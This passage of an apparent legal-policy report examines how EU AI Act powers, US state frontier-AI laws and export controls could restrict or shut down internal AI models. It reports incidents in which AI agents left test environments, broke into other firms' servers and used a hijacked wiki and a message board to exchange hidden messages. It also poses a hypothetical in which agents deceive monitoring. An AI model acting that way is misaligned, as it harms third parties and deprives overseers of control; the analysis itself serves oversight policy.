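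*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Evaluators may ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

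These rules suit internal models well, because employee-level access would let evaluators test the version that staff use. Suitable evaluators may be hard to find, however. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin, and the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

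### The three kinds of measure in Article 93

Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate". Article 93(1) lists three kinds:

- (a) measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) measures to mitigate a systemic risk;
- (c) measures to restrict the making available of the model on the market, or to withdraw or recall it.

Articles 53 and 54 cover technical documentation, copyright policy, a summary of training data and a representative in the EU. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer has never assessed the risks of its internal model, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55 but cannot use point (a) to request that it comply. Point (a) is therefore a poor basis for limiting how a company uses a model.

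Point (b), which covers mitigation measures, is a better basis because it does not mention the market. The Commission can use it only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. The Act does not define mitigation measures, but in the ordinary sense of the words they could include isolating the model from the internet, monitoring its agents, reducing its permissions or suspending its use until the developer has fixed a fault.

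A developer could object that point (c) already covers taking a model out of use and would be redundant if point (b) allowed the same thing. The Commission could answer that point (c) concerns supply to others, while a model can create risks without being supplied to anyone. The developer could also argue that a model without customers poses no systemic risk, because the definition in Article 3 requires a risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain" and such a model has no value chain. But the same definition includes foreseeable harm to public security, and the July agents attacked a company that hosts models and datasets for many other developers. The Commission has a good case under point (b) for containment and monitoring, and a reasonable one for a temporary suspension. A permanent ban on internal use would be much harder to justify as necessary.

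Point (c) clearly allows the Commission to stop a planned release in the EU. The Commission can use it to stop internal use only if that use counts as making the model available on the Union market, so the remedy depends on why the Act covers the model. If the Commission has already established that internal use placed the model on the market, it can argue that the developer is making the model available there and that it may restrict that use. If the Act covers the internal version only because another model from the same pre-training run is on sale, restricting market supply would stop sales of that other model but could allow internal use to continue.

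### Withdrawal and recall of a model

Points 16 and 17 of Article 3 define "recall of an AI system" and "withdrawal of an AI system", but the Act has no equivalent definitions for models. Lawmakers amended other parts of Article 3 in July 2026 but did not add them.

The Commission could apply the definitions to models by analogy. Recall would then include disabling a model's use, but the analogy would also bring in the condition that the provider has made the model available to deployers. Alternatively, the Commission could argue that the terms are undefined for models and that it may interpret them in light of the Act's purpose, without that condition. A developer would reply that nobody should be fined for refusing a measure the law does not describe.

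A court would probably accept that recalling a model includes disabling it for everyone who has received it. It is much less clear that a developer can recall a model it has never supplied to anyone.

The Commission has nevertheless mentioned recall in connection with the summer's incidents. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

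### Could the Commission order a developer to delete the weights?

Article 93 does not mention deletion. The closest basis is point (b), under which the Commission would have to show that deletion was necessary to mitigate the risk. A developer could offer to encrypt the weights and lock them away, as OpenAI did with IM1 after the July attack, and argue that this removes the danger equally well. The Commission could reply that somebody may steal the locked weights or that the company may change its mind. The Commission's reply would be stronger if the developer had already broken a promise to keep a model out of use. Deletion would also destroy evidence that investigators might need.

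The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation lets authorities require that a product be destroyed or otherwise made inoperable. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, and Article 75 gives national authorities the regulation's powers when they assist the AI Office. But these powers concern systems, and a developer can make a system inoperable by disconnecting the model from its tools, without deleting any weights. The Act therefore gives weak support for an order to delete a model's weights. Data-protection authorities would need separate grounds in their own law to order deletion.

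### What happens if a developer refuses

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's substantive rules, to false or missing information and to refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for the information and access violations, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Christoph estimates that a 3% fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

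A request is therefore a demand backed by a fine. Nothing in these articles lets the Commission itself switch off a model, and imposing a fine takes time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also ask to see the evidence in the file. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In the meantime the provider could keep using the model, and it might accept the risk of a fine if it expected large gains from a few more months of use.

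The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission may do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show one on first examination. The regulation's example is preventing a model from being made available on the market. Because this is only an example, the Commission could try to suspend internal use as well.

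The power to order interim measures may not survive a challenge in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Neither provision mentions interim measures, and the regulation's recitals do not explain them. A developer could argue that the Commission used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power.

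### Binding commitments

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take steps against that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

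For internal models, a developer's commitments could achieve more than a formal request from the Commission. A developer could promise to suspend a model on all its servers, admit outside monitors or delete the weights, and the Commission would not have to show that it had the power to demand these steps. The developer would avoid a long dispute without having to concede that the Act covers its unreleased models.

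The Commission could reopen the proceedings if the developer broke its commitment, if the model's risks changed significantly, or if the developer had supplied misleading information. However, Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to prove another infringement or request the measure again.

### Separate powers over AI systems

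A company that builds an agent on its own model has made both a model and an AI system, and the AI Office has separate powers over the system. Since the July 2026 amendment, Article 75 has given the AI Office exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and financial institutions. That competence covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group, as is usual in internal deployment.

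The table compares the two sets of powers. The entries for systems draw on Article 75, Article 75b (on commitments), and CADE's summary of the amendment, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over systems built on the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | On making the model available on the market | On making the system available or putting it into service |
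| Withdrawal and recall | Yes, but the Act does not define them for models | Yes, and the Act defines them for systems |
| Inspection | Access to the model, possibly including weights and hosting infrastructure | On-site inspections |
| Binding commitments | To mitigate a systemic risk | To comply with the Act |
| Financial penalties | Fines | Fines and periodic penalty payments |

Two of these differences favour the system route. Putting into service includes a provider's own use, so the AI Office could in principle stop a company from putting an internal system into service in the EU. The system route also allows periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to set amounts, but it does not expressly let the Commission impose them on model providers.

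These powers are the AI Office's clearest means of stopping internal use, but it can use them only to enforce the Act's duties for AI systems. A typical coding or research assistant has few such duties. High-risk systems have many more, but the amendment postponed the main rules for them to December 2027 for systems in listed fields and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

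### Notification and incident reports

Developers must notify the European Commission of a model that will pass the training threshold. This duty is the AI Office's best chance to learn of an internal model before anything goes wrong, although a developer with no plans for release may dispute that it applies. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, number of users or access to tools. An internal model may have access to many tools even if it has few users, but the Commission would have to know about the model before it could designate it.

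Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, agree to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the whole code. The report must describe the provider's response and analyse the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

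Whether these duties reach an unreleased model such as IM1 depends on how the dispute over scope is resolved. Even if they do, an event counts as a serious incident under Article 3 only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental-rights duties if the agents read personal data. The agents' use of an unauthorised message board, discovered in May, would probably not have qualified, although it was the kind of warning that could have helped prevent the July attack.

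A second case involving OpenAI shows the same difficulty. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, posted about 18,000 times and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was unclear which reporting deadline applied. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the Act covered the models involved.

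### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents on 31 July, two days before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents some providers, says that providers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

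The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, EU governments used "simple request" in a draft of the 2026 amendment to mean a request that AI providers did not have to answer, although they could be fined for distorted data. Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply the information, whatever the letter's title.

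In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which concerns internal testing rather than products. Lawyers told reporters that such testing falls under the Act's research exemption.

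On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel can trigger an evaluation with a formal alert. The publicly reported steps have been talks, requests for information and expert advice. None was a request for measures under Article 93, so the Commission's power to restrict even a public model remains untested.

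### Staff and access to models

The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives slightly different figures from a Commission official, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

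The AI Office did not get quick access to Anthropic's Mythos model, despite public controversy. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission's spokesperson promised at the time to secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the August powers began. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June, after months, to provide access. The Commission knew about Mythos and could ask for it by name, whereas a small team would first have to discover that an internal-only model existed.

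### Models on servers in the United States

Article 54 requires American providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can send requests to the representative, base a fine on the provider's worldwide turnover and collect it from assets in Europe.

The AI Office cannot send officials into a data centre in California. National authorities help it with inspections only on their own territory. The Commission depends on the developer to provide remote access to weights held in the United States, and if the developer refuses, the Commission can only fine it. Checking that a company has stopped using a model would be even harder, because an evaluator sees only the servers and copies that the company reveals.

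Restrictions on making a model available also have a geographical limit. They apply to the Union market, so a developer could comply by cutting off its European staff while engineers in San Francisco kept using the model. Requests for mitigation measures under point (b) are not worded with this limit, because a risk to the Union can originate anywhere. But a developer would probably challenge a request to suspend a model in its home country, and the US government might support the developer. Soares reported that after the EU announced an €890 million competition fine against Google, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

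The Commission has more leverage over an internal model that shares a pre-training run with a product on sale in Europe. It treats all versions from that run as one model, so it could threaten to restrict the product unless the developer dealt with the internal version. If no model from that run is on sale in Europe, the Commission must rely mainly on fines.

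## US state laws that name internal use

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that mentions internal use of frontier models, whereas lawyers have to infer whether the EU AI Act covers it from definitions written for products. The state laws require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to send a state agency summaries of their risk assessments. None of the three laws expressly lets an official stop a model.

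The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The New York State Legislature rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California's law closely, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Parts of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on the same day, and others a year later.

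### Which developers and models are covered

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but only large ones must plan for internal use and report on it.

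These definitions depend on training, so the laws can cover a developer that has released nothing. The laws also define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model kept on a company's own servers can pose a catastrophic risk under them.

The computing threshold is less reliable. A model that achieves the same abilities with computation below the threshold is not a frontier model under these laws, however the company uses it internally. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions to the legislature every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change the definitions itself.

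The laws differ in where they apply. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer that trains and runs a model elsewhere, and keeps its New York staff away from it, could avoid the Act for that model. SB 53 has no such limit and may apply outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois limits its registration rule, but not its other duties, to models in the state.

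Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their models there and across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). That market share gives the states influence over products, but it matters less for internal models, because a company can run them in a state of its choosing without losing customers.

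### What a developer must write down about internal use

Each law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Three of the ten topics it must cover concern unreleased models:

- how the developer reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it keeps unreleased weights from being stolen or altered;
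- how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads SB 53 as requiring a developer to explain what safeguards it has in place before extensive internal use and why it believes they are adequate.

The developer must also comply with its own framework, so if it writes that it will suspend any internal model that evades monitoring, it is legally required to do so. But the company chooses what to promise, and a vague promise is harder to break. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

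Besides publishing its framework, a large developer must send a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California the developer may specify another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to it. The laws require only summaries, not the underlying test results.

The public learns much less about an internal model than about a released one. All three laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model. They define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so they never require this report for a model that only the developer's own staff use.

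| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (one agency); the attorney general also receives incident reports |
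| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
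| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

Illinois's requirement that developers send summaries of internal-use assessments has no separate start date, so it appears to begin in January 2027. But the framework that would commit a developer to making such assessments is not due until 2028. In practice, a developer covered by SB 53 will already have the framework California requires and can send Illinois much the same summary.

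The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The rules do not protect an engineer who works with an internal model every day but has no safety role, though both Acts preserve the states' general whistleblower laws.

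The main penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three Acts sets a penalty for failing to do so. The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

### Can an official order an internal model restricted or deleted?

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty if it fails to file a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports and pass some on, but the Act does not let it order a developer to do anything to a model.

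SB 53 provides for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only in its whistleblower rules. An employee who has suffered retaliation can ask a court for temporary relief, which stays in force even if the developer appeals. Such an order could give the employee their job back. Using it against the model the employee complained about would be hard to justify, because the violation before the court is the retaliation. A developer could also argue from these rules that the California Legislature knew how to authorise injunctions and chose not to authorise them against models.

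New York and Illinois come slightly closer to a power over use. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule covers internal models because "operate" does not require a customer. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a developer that has not filed can cure the violation by filing and paying its share of the state agency's costs. If it refuses, the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. Neither state's Act lets the agency refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

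The New York State Legislature also let the new office write rules to carry out the Act. The office may consider requiring further reporting, such as information after an incident. A rule requiring developers to shut models down would go well beyond this, and a developer would have a good case against it.

All three Acts preserve remedies under other laws. An attorney general might therefore sue under a general statute against unlawful business practices, arguing that a violation of the AI law is such a practice. A court that agreed would probably tailor its order to the violation, for example by telling the developer to file a missing summary or follow its framework. The order would stop the model only if the framework itself required the developer to stop it. Deletion would be even harder to obtain, because none of the Acts requires a developer to delete a model.

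### What SB 1047 would have allowed

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown had to cover training, the model and all its derivatives under the developer's control, so it would have included models that never left the company. The bill would also have prohibited a developer from using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

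Even SB 1047 would not have let any official switch off a model directly. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, using evidence about a system the state might never have seen. But the judge would have had a clear basis for ordering a developer to stop using an internal model, and the bill would already have required the developer to have the technical means to comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, worked the report's emphasis on transparency into a new law, SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 explicitly requires reporting on internal use, but it omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and the attorney general's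 ability to seek an injunction.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act changed it in a similar direction. IAPP reports that the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### If an internal model escapes its test environment

Suppose a large developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and staff in New York and Chicago who all use the same unreleased frontier model. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company discovers that agents running on this model have left a test environment, broken into another firm's servers and copied files, without hurting anyone.

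The developer must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident", and under all three laws it may not be. Three of the definition's four branches cover death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A break-in that costs the victim a few million dollars falls under none of these three branches.

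The remaining branch covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes such behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the agents hid their activity from the company's monitoring, the developer probably has to report, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the company that runs it. If the agents found an open route to the internet and used it, the developer can argue that they deceived nobody. The same question applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when only SB 53 was in force.

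If the deception branch applies, the developer must file:

- with New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March;
- with the Illinois agency and attorney general, by the same time;
- with California's Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March.

These deadlines apply if the company understood on Monday what had happened. In New York and Illinois, the time limit can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to have a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An alert that staff dismissed the previous week could be important evidence of when it started.

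All three laws also set a 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this requirement has a large gap. If the agents are inside a hospital's network but have not yet injured anyone or deceived the developer, there may be no critical safety incident, so the deadline may not apply. An emergency rule should not rely on companies to warn the hospital voluntarily, even though any sensible company would.

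The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. The reporting systems that the states must set up also cover whether internal use was involved. The laws do not require the developer to say where the weights are, how many copies exist or whether the model is still running, and an official would need those facts to have the model stopped.

The agencies can review the report, ask the company questions and alert other parts of government. California and Illinois name the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies as possible recipients. New York's office can inform any other government body and must consider informing the attorney general. An attorney general could sue if the report was late or the developer had broken its framework, but the developer decides throughout whether to keep the model running. The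 three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests, so other companies exposed to the same agents might hear nothing from the state.

If the escape does not qualify as a critical safety incident, the developer does not have to file an incident report. The states might first learn of it from a summary of the company's next risk assessment, weeks or months later. The original RAISE Act would have handled the case better. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, its definition of "safety incident" included both a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, provided the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The escape plausibly fits both categories, and neither required injury or deception.

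### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments made at fixed points even though the systems keep changing, and regulators' lack of information about what happens inside the company. Illinois has since passed its law, which changes part of their account.

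Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how many use it, how deeply it is connected to other systems or how far the company relies on its output. The Illinois General Assembly copied the phrase without defining it either. The ambiguity affects less than they suggest, because "extensively" appears in only one of the framework's ten topics. The topic on managing internal risk and the duty to send summaries apply however much a company uses a model internally.

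A more serious weakness is that the summaries cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that has not assessed a model has nothing to summarise. The developer's framework must explain how it assesses internal risks, but the developer decides when the framework requires an assessment. A company could write that it assesses research prototypes only once they reach a certain level of capability, and the state would receive no summary of their risks until then.

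Kwon and Casper illustrate the second gap with a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change looked important enough to disclose. The Illinois law does little about this because its audit happens only once a year, less often than the quarterly summaries. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for reports after specified changes, such as giving a model permission to start training runs, but it would first have to decide which changes matter.

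Illinois has done the most to narrow the third gap. Kwon and Casper wrote in January that neither California nor New York had any independent way to verify what a company reported, and that the RAISE Act did not protect whistleblowers. Both statements are still true. Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. This should let auditors see internal-use assessments that the state receives only in summary.

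The audit also has limits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on company premises and take no notes. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting duties, not whether a model is safe to use. The state then receives a redacted report. One provision still treats models as products. It requires a developer to keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but an internal-only model is never "deployed" as the Act defines the word.

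Registration helps with the simpler problem of knowing which companies to ask. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act identifies developers but not their internal systems, and the same is true of the Illinois register. California has no registration requirement, so it may have to work out for itself which companies have crossed the computing threshold.

SB 53 also restricts what California can do with the information it receives. The law expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services pass on incident reports and employees' complaints. It has no such provision for summaries of internal-use assessments, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. If a summary describes a risky internal model, the office may therefore be unsure whether it can tell the attorney general, who enforces the law. New York, by contrast, lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies.

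### Putting the laws into practice

*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies verify their claims. The report argues that early choices, including how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort information about incidents, will shape the system for years. It says California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for a response to AI that fully automates AI research, a use that would be largely internal.

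SB 53 gives officials little power to verify what companies report about internal models. The Office of Emergency Services has no right under the Act to test a model, inspect servers or demand the data behind a summary. Officials can compare a company's summary with its framework and with what its employees tell them, and they can ask for more information, but the Act does not oblige the company to answer.

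The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument against writing technical standards into a statute. It is a weaker argument against a power to suspend a particular model after a serious incident, because lawmakers can create that power without predicting how models will develop.

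### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. An earlier attempt in Congress to restrict state AI laws failed when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision from a larger bill, according to the Cato Institute.

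The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Its December 2025 executive order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, and New York enacted the RAISE Act soon afterwards, as IAPP reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the Justice Department would have to convince a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Illinois still passed its bill, with almost unanimous support from both parties. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told reporters that the state was "pretty independent", according to Fortune (2026).

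Several members of Congress have since proposed federal rules. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a separate framework in the autumn. Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state rules, because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing.

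The dispute was still open at the end of November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws, and has opposed every federal move to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress overrode the three laws and imposed its own duties only on released products, developers would no longer have to send any state a summary of their internal models' risks.

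## US export controls and access by foreign staff

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered a company to cut off people's access to a frontier model, including access by its own employees. The department used export law, which controls transfers of technology to foreigners. Such a transfer can happen within a single US office, without a sale or public release. None of the three state AI laws expressly gives an official the power to issue such an order.

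### How an export can happen inside one building

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports on national security and foreign policy grounds, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS also keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence to export a listed item, depending on its destination and how the recipient will use it.

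*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the statutory definition of technology as information "in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A company can therefore export technology without shipping anything, for example by showing a controlled chip design to a visiting engineer.

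Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, the law treats the company as having exported the design to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents ("green card" holders) are not foreign persons, so the rule does not cover releases to them.

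How the rule applies to AI models depends largely on what counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone direct access to the weights is probably a release. Sending prompts to a model is different because the user sees only the answers. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "potential access" to it is not enough. The rule therefore applies much more clearly to engineers at an AI company who handle the weight files than to colleagues who only use the model through a chat window.

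Commerce can require a licence for an item that is not on its control list by sending an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and does not publish them. They take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce could send one about a model unknown to the public, if Commerce itself knew about it.

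### What became of the January 2025 rule on weights

In its last days, the Biden administration added model weights to the control list for the first time. The new entry, numbered 4E091 according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips. The entry covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. An internal-only frontier model could easily fit that description.

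Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it.

In a May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not finished repealing it. Many lawyers nevertheless describe it as rescinded. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm briefing, reported that BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, in September. Until a repeal is final, Commerce could resume enforcing the rule faster than it could write a new one.

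Commerce has also withdrawn its June 2026 order, so it is not publicly known to be enforcing any control specific to frontier weights or access to frontier models. General restrictions, such as those on dealings with foreign military-intelligence bodies, still apply. Commerce keeps is-informed letters private, so outsiders cannot rule out that another developer has received one.

### The order of 12 June 2026

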